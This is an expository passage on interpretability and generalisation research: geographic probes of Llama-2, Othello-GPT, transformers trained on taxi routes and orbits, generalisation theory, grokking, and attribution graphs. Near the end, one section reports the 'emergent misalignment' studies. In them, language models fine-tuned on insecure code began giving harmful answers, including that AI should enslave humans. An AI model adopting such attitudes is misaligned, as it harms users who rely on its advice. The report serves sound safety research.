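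*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) suggests how a network might use this arrangement. Its researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on an artificial task. The networks first learned the facts they were shown, then how to combine them, and only later how to apply a relation from one category to another. This last skill appeared after the vectors in the different categories had lined up, as the countries and capitals do in word2vec's chart. The researchers found signs of the same mechanism in existing language models. But the skill depended heavily on training settings, and larger networks did not always do better at it. Word-pair counts alone cannot explain these differences, because a text contains the same pairs whatever the size of the network trained on it.

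## Whether the network has a map of the world or a record of word use

Word counts alone can put neighbouring American states close together. So when researchers find geography inside a large language model, it may be only a good record of which words go together, or it may be a map, meaning a structure the model can use to answer new questions about where things are. Since 2023, several groups have run experiments that bear on this question.

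### Reading coordinates off Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places from around the world. They gave each name to Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes, at the end of the name. Then they fitted a probe, in this case a linear read-out of the activations that estimates the place's latitude and longitude. The fitting procedure looks for the weights $W$ that make this sum as small as possible:

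$$\sum_i \lVert y_i-Wa_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the true position of place $i$ and $a_i$ is its list of activations. The second term penalises large weights, which would help the probe memorise its examples, and $\lambda$ sets how severe the penalty is. The researchers fitted the weights on some of the places and scored the probe on the others with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

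where $\hat y_i$ is the probe's estimate and $\bar y$ is the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that gives every place the average position scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative score.

The probe scored 0.88 on the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.91 on the largest. More flexible probes did only slightly better, so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the model lays out positions along straight directions. Results for time were similar, with scores of 0.79 to 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died. For places within New York City, the scores were only 0.22 to 0.36. They interpreted the results as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics and have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They added that a static map is not yet a model of how things cause one another.

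They raised the most serious objection themselves. If Llama-2 had a separate marker for each country and no other geography, the probe could still learn during fitting that the marker for France goes with about 46 degrees north and 2 degrees east. It would then put every French place at the centre of France, and the chart would look like a map of the world even though the geography came from the coordinates people supplied.

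To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out when fitting the probe, then used the probe to locate places in that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself. Leaving the country out raised this share from 7% to 16% for the largest model, where random guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put places in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, because the model could also have markers for regions that cross borders.

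### How far fixed word vectors get

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) fitted the same kind of probe to fixed word vectors, including word2vec's, for the same places. He represented each place name by the average of its words' vectors, with no further computation on the name. This baseline reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, so word associations alone can predict about half of the variation in coordinates.

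He also looked for words whose vectors were especially similar to those of places in one part of the world. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were closer to places in the east, the names of American universities to places in the west, and "dengue", a tropical disease, to places in the south. A probe can combine thousands of such hints into a rough position even though none of these words is a coordinate.

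With averaged word vectors, "Paris" has the same vector whether the place is in France or Texas, so Barenholtz tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. A program learns each article's vector from the words around links to that article and from the articles it is linked with. The table gives his results for the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. The last column shows how well the probe orders places from south to north within their own country, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Pythia-2.8B is an open language model less than half the size of the smallest Llama-2.

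| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 |

Barenholtz describes the article vectors as matching Pythia. They match it on R², but their typical error is twice as large. R² is based on squared errors, so a few very large errors lower the score as much as many moderate ones, and Pythia can be much closer for most places and still get the same score. The article vectors also have an advantage over a language model, because someone has already determined which Paris the name refers to.

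Barenholtz's main finding is that a high R² requires very little geographic information. About 96% of the variation in the places' coordinates is between countries. A predictor that is given only a place's country and returns that country's average position scores 0.96, higher than every language model tested. When Barenholtz replaced each Llama-2 estimate of latitude with the average estimate for the true country, the score rose from 0.88 to 0.93, even though this discarded all the probe's information about positions within the country. He concludes that most of Llama-2's advantage over word vectors comes from sorting places into the right country. Richer word associations could do that too, since places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions.

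One of Barenholtz's further tests is more favourable to Llama-2. He removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. The overall score fell almost to zero, as expected, but the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had missed this finer information because its weights were used to tell countries apart. When he also removed what fixed word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has some information about positions within countries that averaged word vectors do not account for, although correlations of that size give only an imprecise map.

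In the hardest test, which left out a whole continent, every representation scored below zero. For places in the Americas, half of Llama-2's longitude estimates were wrong by more than 150 degrees. Predictions were better when Gurnee and Tegmark left out countries, but a left-out country still has neighbours among the examples. The failure on continents is less damaging than it looks, because a probe fitted without the Americas has hardly any examples far west of Greenwich and must extrapolate how the model's numbers convert into degrees there. Nobody has yet read a coordinate system for the whole globe off these models, but the cause could be the conversion rather than the models.

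If places that are closer together appear together more often in text, as the theory of word counts assumes, then a good record of word use already contains a rough map, and the two descriptions overlap. High probe scores are consistent with both, so the difference must lie in what the model can do with the information.

### What the names give away

Some of the information is in the names themselves. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) counted the runs of two to four characters in each name, such as "burg" or "stan", and fitted standard prediction programs to the counts, without using a language model or word vectors. For the world's places, this reached an R² of 0.61, about as good as the averaged word vectors, partly because roughly a quarter of the names include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County".

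Garg treats this score as a floor and asks how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the probe covers:

$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{1-R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

For the world's places, spelling alone scores 0.61 and the largest Llama-2 model scores 0.91, so the model closes (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.77, of the gap between spelling and a perfect score. The finding about the world's places therefore still holds. The suggestion that large models may form maps of individual cities has weaker support, at least for New York. Spelling alone scores 0.33 there, because names often contain a borough or a street number, and the published scores are 0.22, which is lower, and 0.36, which is only slightly higher.

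Garg's floor is lower than Barenholtz's in that it includes no information about how people use words beyond what the probe learns from its own examples. Beating it shows that Llama-2 contributes geographical information from its training, but that information could still consist of word associations.

The same check raises doubts about a study of smaller spaces. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama-3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found that a probe could recover the relation almost perfectly. But the sentence states the relation, so anyone could recover it by looking for the word "above". More interestingly, they claim that the direction for "above and left" is close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "left". When they reduced the activations to a few dimensions, the angle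 between the combined direction and the sum averaged about 6 degrees. In the full activations it was about 67 degrees, so this additive pattern describes only a small part of what the model computes.

### Information in the network and information it uses

A probe can show that a network's activations contain enough information to work out a place's position, but the later layers may ignore the weighted sum that the probe picked out. Similarly, a listener can often tell from someone's accent where they grew up, but the speaker does not use the accent to find the way home. To show that a model uses some information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's output changes to match.

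Gurnee and Tegmark found single units in Llama-2 whose values followed time or place. When they fixed one of the time units at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song or book appeared. When they set one of the place units to zero, many of the predictions that worsened most were about Europe, including one in a sentence that called Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in "Europe". These units clearly affect the output, but a unit that only marks European topics would have the same effect as the place unit, so the test does not show that the model uses coordinates.

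Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, a different group from the one that declared AGI achieved in *Nature*, edited the encoded positions themselves. They worked with two models of under two billion adjustable numbers, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Having fitted a probe for a city's position, they calculated which change to the activations $h$ would reduce the error $L$ in the probe's estimate, made the change, and repeated it:

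$$h_{t+1}=h_t-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

The researchers also trained a separate program to name a city's country from the model's last layer. The program became more accurate when the edits moved cities closer to their true positions and less accurate when they moved cities away. Random changes to GPT-Neo made no difference. When the researchers moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and Japan's fell, but not by enough to change the answer. This shows that the edited information reaches the last layer, but not that the models use it, because the researchers added the program that named the country.

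For GPT-Neo, Chen and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, in which the model itself completed a sentence saying which country the city is in. Making the model's internal city positions more accurate raised its accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while making them less accurate cut it almost to zero. The researchers suggest that the model was already close to its best possible accuracy, so edits could lower it much more than raise it. But repeated edits can also disrupt a network's calculations whatever information they target, and the researchers report no random edits of the same size for this test. The result is compatible with a map that the model uses, but such disruption could explain everything except the tiny improvement.

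In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can use its geographic knowledge, without altering the model's activations. They further trained the model on text that contained only distances between an unnamed city and known cities. Afterwards the model could state that the city was Paris and answer other questions on that basis, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning.

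One distance is not enough to locate a city. A city about 340 km from London could be anywhere on a circle around London. If it is also about 880 km from Berlin, only two points are possible, and a distance of about 1,050 km from Madrid determines which one is right. The model had to combine facts from separate documents with what it had already learned about the other cities, which a fixed list of numbers for each word cannot do by itself.

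This is better evidence of use than any probe score, but it does not show that the model calculates with positions. The web contains many statements of how far Paris is from other capitals, so the model may have matched the list of distances against ones it had memorised. A village whose distances nobody has published would be a harder test. The same researchers trained models on only the results of individual coin flips, and the models could then state whether the coin was biased. No web page could have supplied that answer, so the result is good evidence that training can turn scattered observations into a fact the model can state.

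### A board that the network has to work out

Board games make a cleaner test because they involve no word associations. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of the game Othello. Players take turns to put a disc on a board of 64 squares. If the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. The records list only the squares played, so working out who owns a disc means tracking the flips. In Garg's check on 1,000 random games, the network predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions.

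Li and colleagues found that flexible probes could read the state of each square from the network's activations with 88% to 98% accuracy. Garg then found that someone who remembered who placed each disc but ignored every flip would be right 80% of the time. In his reruns, a simple linear probe for black, white or empty reached only 74%. This is below 80%, so it isn't evidence that the network represents the board. A flexible probe reached 89%.

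The probe's results depend on the labels it uses. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both colours. When Garg's linear probe classified squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", it reached 99% accuracy, compared with 81% for the method that ignores flips. That is 92% of the possible improvement, so the network does track which discs have been flipped.

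Li and colleagues had also edited the board encoded in the activations, and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. Othello-GPT therefore has a model of the board and uses it, although it was trained only to predict the next move. This shows that such training can produce a world model, but it is much weaker evidence about geography in a language model, since the whole world of Othello has 64 squares and the rules determine every position exactly.

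The change from 74% to 99% is also relevant to the left-out continents, because a probe can fail when the researcher looks for the information in the wrong form. Degrees of longitude may be the wrong form for a model whose training never required them.

### Good directions and an impossible street map

Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, judged a network by its outputs. They trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride had a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, and the network had to predict the next turn. The most accurate version, trained on rides that wandered at random, made legal turns 99% of the time.

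The researchers then reconstructed the street map implied by the network's routes. They kept every intersection in its real position and added an invented street only when a route made no sense without one. The resulting map contained streets that run in physically impossible directions. To check whether a few slips could have caused this, they added random errors to correct routes and reconstructed a map from those. The network's directions also became much worse when the researchers forced it to detour away from its destination on three quarters of the moves. They concluded that the network was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

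In September 2026 Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the same network. They could reliably identify almost every intersection from the network's activations. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination and checked whether the network's next move would finish the ride from there. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, it did on at least one ride. In another test they set the encoded position, gave the network a turn to take, and looked at which intersection's encoding became more active. The correct intersection ranked first for 77% of the streets and in the top five for 93%.

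Some of the network's activations also encode the direction of the destination. Without them, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The bad routes come instead from interference between the network's representations of different intersections. The network has to represent 4,516 intersections with 1,600 numbers, so their patterns overlap and each one partly activates others. This is usually harmless, because intersections with similar patterns tend to allow the same turns. On long rides that are still far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and a wrong intersection can become the most active, which leads the network to make a turn that doesn't exist where the taxi really is. Such conditions were very rare in training, where rides began 9 moves from the destination, compared with typically 32 in the map test.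 In one common type of error, removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal turn by 80%.

So the network has a largely correct map but sometimes misidentifies its position on it. The errors that Vafa and colleagues found are real, and they would matter to a passenger whatever their cause. But Vafa and colleagues were wrong, at least for this network, to infer from impossible routes that the map was incoherent. A system can give good answers without a map and bad answers with one, so its outputs can mislead us about whether it has one.

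The network's unreliability may matter more than the map for the argument about AGI. A general intelligence has to handle new kinds of cases, and this network failed on rides longer than those it was trained on.

### Orbits without gravity

Planetary orbits show how predicting something well differs from understanding what causes it. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which Isaac Newton explained by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Newton's law also covers tides, comets and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on orbits and tested whether it had learned Newton's law.

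The network predicted the paths of planets well, even in solar systems it had not seen. To find out how it made these predictions, the researchers used a method they call an inductive bias probe. They gave the network a small amount of data on a related problem, the forces on planets, and studied how it extended that data to new cases. A network that had already organised its knowledge around Newton's law should predict the new forces correctly. Instead, this network predicted forces that followed a nonsensical law, which the researchers recovered with a program that searches for the formula that best fits the data.

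Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network began training with no information that neighbouring bins were close together. During training, it formed only a partial map of positions. A linear probe of the map scored an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds.

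Liu and colleagues call that score far from satisfactory, while Gurnee and Tegmark regard 0.88 as evidence of a map of the world. Both judgements are reasonable, because the required accuracy depends on the use. Anyone calculating a gravitational force needs precise distances, but a rough position is enough to say which continent a city is on.

Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network continuous coordinates instead of bins, and they added noise to its training examples so that small errors would not build up over a long prediction. The change that mattered most for Newton's law was to let the network see only the most recent positions. Newton's law needs no more than that. For short time steps $\Delta t$, it implies

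$$r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2r(t)-r(t-\Delta t)-\frac{GM\,r(t)}{|r(t)|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $r$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ is the sun's mass. The right-hand side contains just the current position and the one before it. With a long history to draw on, the network fitted an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have. With a short history it could not do this, and representations of Newton's force appeared in its activations.

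The ellipse and the force law predict an undisturbed planet's path about equally well. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, the ellipse would no longer fit, while the force law would need only another term for the star's gravity. Better predictions of familiar orbits therefore do not show whether the network could handle a new kind of case.

This weakens the claim that transformers cannot learn such laws. It does little to support the idea that they will learn them unprompted, because Liu and colleagues chose the short history knowing that the laws of motion depend only on the recent past.

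### An experiment that would separate the two readings

A decisive experiment on places in a language model would have to separate a place's location from the words around its name. Barenholtz proposes using places whose location differs from what their names and neighbours suggest. Researchers could combine this with the method of Treutlein and colleagues by inventing a town. Some training documents would give its distances to a dozen known cities, which together put it in northern Norway. Others would never mention its location but be full of Spanish surnames, olive groves and bullfights.

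The town's activations should be close to those of Spanish towns if the model only records word use, and to those of Norwegian towns if it has a map. A model with a map should also be able to answer questions that no document covers, such as how much daylight the town gets in December or which of two villages is nearer. Some mixture of the two is likely, and it would be useful to know the proportions. Barenholtz's largest model was Llama-2-7B, from 2023, so the experiment should also include much larger and newer models.

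A second step would test whether the model uses the coordinates. Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo to another continent, which changes its country as well as its coordinates, whereas moving a little-known Russian town a thousand kilometres east would leave it in Russia. If the model uses coordinates, its answers about the nearest city, the time of sunrise and the distance to Moscow should shift to match the new position, while its answers about the town's language and currency stay the same. Random edits of equal size should not produce these shifts. If the answers about distance also stayed the same, the model would not be using the position the probe read, however accurate that reading was.

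## Why researchers often cannot explain larger networks

Word statistics explain the arrangement of word2vec's vectors, but nobody has a comparable explanation for a large language model. Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimistic about the field in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), but they acknowledge that it has "no unified scientific framework" for why or how neural networks do so many tasks so well.

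People who say that nobody knows why deep learning works may mean that nobody knows why training produces networks that do well on new data rather than networks that only memorise their examples. Or they may mean that nobody knows what calculation a particular trained network carries out. Someone can understand either of these without the other, as a horse breeder can know why selection produces faster horses without knowing how a horse's muscles work.

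### Networks that can memorise anything

Statistical learning theory, the textbook account of learning from examples, starts from the problem that a perfect score can come from luck. If 1,024 students guess at random on ten true-or-false questions, on average one will get every answer right. That score doesn't help predict how the student will do on the next test. In a network design, each possible setting of the adjustable numbers is like one of these students, and training picks a setting that matches the examples. If the design has a setting to match any possible set of answers, a perfect match is little evidence that the network will do well on new examples.

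One measure of this flexibility is Rademacher complexity. It gives each of $n$ examples $x_i$ a random label $\sigma_i$, either +1 or −1, and asks how well the best candidate $h$ can match the labels:

$$\mathcal{R}=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\max_{h}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}$ means the average over all random labellings. If the result is close to 0, the candidates cannot fit noise, and low training error is a good sign of low error on new data. If it is 1, they can fit any labelling, and the theory gives no guarantee about new data. Textbooks therefore recommended small models, or penalties that keep a large model simple.

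In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that successful image networks are at the worst end of this scale. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random one. A frog might now be labelled a truck, so there was no pattern linking images to labels for the networks to learn. The researchers expected training to fail or slow down badly, but it took only somewhat longer than usual, and the networks fitted the random labels as well as the real ones.

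| Network | Labels | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, with two safeguards against memorising | Real | 100% | 89.05% |
| Inception, without them | Real | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception, without them | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain three-layer network, without them | Real | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain three-layer network, without them | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

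Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The version of Inception in the table had about 1.65 million adjustable numbers for 50,000 training images. On a larger collection, another version matched 95.20% of more than a million labels chosen at random from a thousand categories.

The result is a problem for any guarantee based only on a network's flexibility. Both Inception runs without safeguards used the same design and images, so such a guarantee must be the same for both. With random labels, accuracy fell by about 90 percentage points between training and testing, so the guarantee must allow for a fall that large. With real labels it fell by 14 points, and the theory could not explain the difference. The safeguards that textbooks recommend don't explain it either, since they raised test accuracy by only about three points. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign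 interpolation and Occam's razor*, the theorems are still true, but networks like these do not meet their conditions.

### Choosing among perfect fits

When many settings fit the examples perfectly, something other than the fit has to decide which one training reaches. A tiny model shows how this can happen. It has two adjustable numbers and a single training example, which requires that

$$w_1+w_2=2$$

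The settings (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit. Training starts at (0, 0) and makes small corrections to reduce the error. Both numbers affect the error equally, so each correction changes them by the same amount, and training ends at (1, 1). Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest sum of squares: 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (5, −3). This preference for small numbers comes from the training procedure, although no one specified it. Zhang and colleagues noted that it holds for linear models in general.

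The same preference helps to explain double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described in 2019. (Belkin later co-wrote the *Nature* article that declared AGI achieved.) As designers enlarge a model, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the textbooks predict. The error peaks at about the size where the model can just fit every training example, then falls again as the model grows, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

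At the peak, the model has hardly any ways to fit the data perfectly, so its curve has to bend sharply to pass through every mislabelled or unusual example. A larger model has many perfect fits, and the one with the smallest numbers can be much smoother. With a third number in the tiny model, the smallest fit becomes (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), and the sum of squares falls from 2 to 1⅓.

### Whether old theory already covers it

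Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. He reproduces the effect with a 150th-degree polynomial, penalising the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. The polynomial fits a simple curve to simple data but can also fit pure noise perfectly. This behaviour requires only a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions.

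He also points to a theorem, decades old, about the one network that training picks rather than all the networks it could have picked. Before seeing the data, someone gives every possible network $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h)\le\hat{R}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(h)}+\log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

$R(h)$ is the network's error rate on new data, and $\hat{R}(h)$ is its error rate on the $n$ training examples. If short descriptions get more weight, a network that fits into a file of $K$ bits can have a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so networks that compress well get a tight limit on how far $R(h)$ can exceed $\hat{R}(h)$.

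Inception's 1.65 million numbers, stored at 32 bits each, take up about 53 million bits. With $\delta$ set to 0.05, the theorem limits the network's error rate on CIFAR-10 to roughly 1,900%, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. If the trained network could be compressed to 8,000 bits and still fit every example, the limit would be about 24%. A network that fits random labels cannot be compressed that far, because recording one of ten labels for each of 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits. That gives a limit of about 107%, which is uninformative, as it should be when there is nothing to learn. The theorem can therefore distinguish the real labels from the random ones, which Rademacher complexity cannot do. Wilson cites a calculation by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a network with millions of adjustable numbers on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%.

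Wilson doubts that the step-by-step training procedure is the main source of the preference for simplicity. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues drew networks' settings at random until they found a set that fitted the examples, and the resulting networks did about as well on new data as trained ones. This suggests that the great majority of settings that fit the examples also generalise well.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to how such accounts use the word "simple". In the textbook theory, a small enough set of candidates provably makes training results trustworthy, whatever the world is like. The new accounts concern the simplicity of a single network, but the same network can have a short description in one language and a long one in another. The theorem holds whatever weights are assigned to the networks, but it is useful only if the networks that fit the data happen to have large weights,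 which depends on the data. The researchers also cite evidence that the preference for simple networks suits photographs better than tables of figures. In their view, calling this preference Occam's razor presents a substantial assumption as a general principle.

Wilson has a partial answer, because anyone can measure the size of the compressed file. If a network fits the data and compresses well, the limit holds without further assumptions about the world. But a full explanation must also include why such a network existed and why training found it, which the theorem doesn't cover.

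In *Position* (2025), the Oxford physicists Zhang and Louis question even the tight limits. They separated the parts of calculations like those of Lotfi and colleagues and found that compression had caused the networks to make many errors on the training data, although modern networks usually make almost none. Those errors accounted for most of the limit's value. The part meant to measure complexity hardly changed as the physicists added training data, whether the images were photographs or handwritten digits. A limit can therefore be close to the true error without showing what causes that error.

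Other measures did worse. The path norm, a popular one, changed by a factor of about a million when Zhang and Louis altered a single training setting, while the network's error on new data barely changed. The most reliable measure in their tests was the probability that a network with random settings would fit the training examples. It ranked collections of images correctly by difficulty and tracked the fall in error as the training data grew. However, they could calculate it only by treating the network as infinitely wide, which leaves out feature learning, the process by which a network forms new representations, such as those that put "Tuesday" near "Thursday". Wilson lists representation learning among the things that still set neural networks apart, and says it is not entirely clear why they are so efficient at it.

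This theory is also limited in what it could contribute to the argument about AGI, because it covers only new data drawn at random from the same source as the training data. Even a complete solution to the puzzle would not explain how a network performs on new kinds of cases.

### Learned weights and shared units

Researchers can read every number in an open network and record every step of its calculation. According to Simon and colleagues, the network is hard to understand because it is complex, not because its workings are hidden. A programmer divides a program into parts, gives each part a job and a name, and can explain the choices later. Training changes millions or billions of numbers in whatever way reduces the error, without requiring each part of the network to do one job.

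The simplest hope would be that each unit in a network responds to one concept, but many units respond to several unrelated ones. This lets a network represent more concepts than it has units. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent cats, taxes and volcanoes. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{cats}=(1,\,0)\qquad\text{taxes}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)\qquad\text{volcanoes}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

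When the text is about cats, the two units have the values 1 and 0. The next layer can check for a concept by multiplying these values by the concept's own numbers and adding the results. The check for cats gives 1, and the checks for taxes and volcanoes both give −½, which the network can set to zero. If a text is about both cats and taxes, the checks for those two concepts each give only ½. This does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together.

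The first unit takes part in all three concepts, so a researcher who looked only at that unit could not give it a sensible name. The overlapping intersections in the Manhattan taxi network had the same cause. In a language model, the overlaps involve far more concepts and many layers.

### A small network decoded in full

Researchers have overcome these difficulties in small networks with simple tasks. The best-known case is modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers on this task and worked out the algorithm the networks had learned (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They used the 113 numbers from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

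The networks soon answered every training question correctly but failed on new ones. They suddenly began to answer new questions correctly only after much more training. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The learned algorithm turns addition into rotation. The network first places each number $a$ on a circle, at the point

$$(\cos\omega a,\ \sin\omega a),\qquad \omega=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

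where $k$ is a whole number. The months lie on a circle in word vectors because of how often their names occur together, whereas these numbers do so because the task wraps round. To add $b$, the network rotates the point further, using an identity from school trigonometry:

$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b$$

Finally, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes, it gives every possible answer $c$ a score of

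$$\cos\omega(a+b-c)$$

The score is 1 when $c$ is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. For 100 + 50 with $k=1$, the right answer, 37, scores 1 and its neighbour 38 scores 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. With $k=40$, 38 scores −0.61, but some other wrong answers come close to 1. The network therefore adds the scores for several values of $k$, and only the right answer scores 1 on all of them.

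Once they had decoded the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. The network first memorised the training answers. The rotation algorithm then grew gradually, but accuracy on new questions stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered with its output. Accuracy jumped only when training removed the memorised answers in the last phase.

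Vikrant Varma and colleagues proposed a reason for this order. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights. Memorising needs more weight for every extra example, while the general algorithm needs the same amount however many there are. With enough examples, the general algorithm incurs a smaller penalty and eventually replaces memorisation. If this explanation is right, a network that has already learned the general algorithm should go back to memorising if training continues on too few examples. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), experiments confirmed this prediction, which supports the explanation much more strongly than fitting already known effects would.

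Even this success does not automatically carry over to other networks. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that some networks solve the same problem with a different algorithm, which researchers named "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" algorithm. Modular addition also has a short, exact solution that mathematicians already knew, so the researchers could recognise it, but nobody has a formula for the right way to continue a news article.

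### From Dallas to Austin

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing how a language model gets from a prompt to an answer. Its researchers first separated the model's overlapping patterns of activity into "features", each ideally corresponding to a single concept. They then took one prompt at a time and measured how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. They drew the result as a chart called an attribution graph.

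In their best-known example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. The model could have memorised a direct link between the two cities or worked out the state first, and the graph showed both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin", while a direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. This change shows that the model uses the intermediate step, as editing the board showed for Othello-GPT.

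The same work found signs of shared concepts across languages. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights that the model used similar circuits (sets of connected features) for the same prompt in three languages. Sharing circuits in this way goes well beyond placing words for similar things near one another.

Anthropic's researchers write on their research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that the method gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are success cases. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. Each graph covers only one prompt, so tracing the answer about Dallas doesn't show how the model handles every question about capitals. Simon and colleagues call this field "largely a qualitative science" because it relies heavily on human judgement. A person has to decide,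 for instance, that a certain feature means "Texas".

### When a lesson spreads too far

Networks sometimes generalise in ways that surprise the people who train them. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained several language models on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as intended, but they also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of such questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers about 20% of the time. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

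Their comparisons with other training data narrowed down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. It also mattered whether the examples showed someone giving bad code to a person who had not asked for it. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one version of Qwen, a Chinese family of models.

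Researchers at OpenAI attributed the effect to the characters in training text. A model trained on fiction, news and online arguments has representations of many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. Training on harmful code strengthens the pattern for a malicious speaker, which then affects answers on every subject. The researchers found such a pattern in GPT-4o's activations, and training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that the new training weakens the model's earlier safety training. Both explanations could be true, since a weaker safeguard and a stronger malicious pattern could produce the same answers.

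If the OpenAI researchers are right, the effect has the same source as useful generalisation. What a model learns about Tuesday also affects how it handles Thursday because the two words have similar vectors. In their account, training on bad code affects medical or political advice because the model represents the malice in both similarly. Researchers identified this link only after the harmful answers had appeared. Without a list of what a model's representations have in common, they cannot reliably predict which other topics new training will affect.

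### What researchers could explain by late 2026

Researchers have fully explained only simple cases, such as how fixed word vectors are arranged, the algorithm for modular addition, and why linear models can fit noise without much harm. They have also used theory to solve some practical problems for larger networks. For example, engineers can choose the size of the training steps on a small network and use nearly the same value on a much wider one, which avoids expensive trials.

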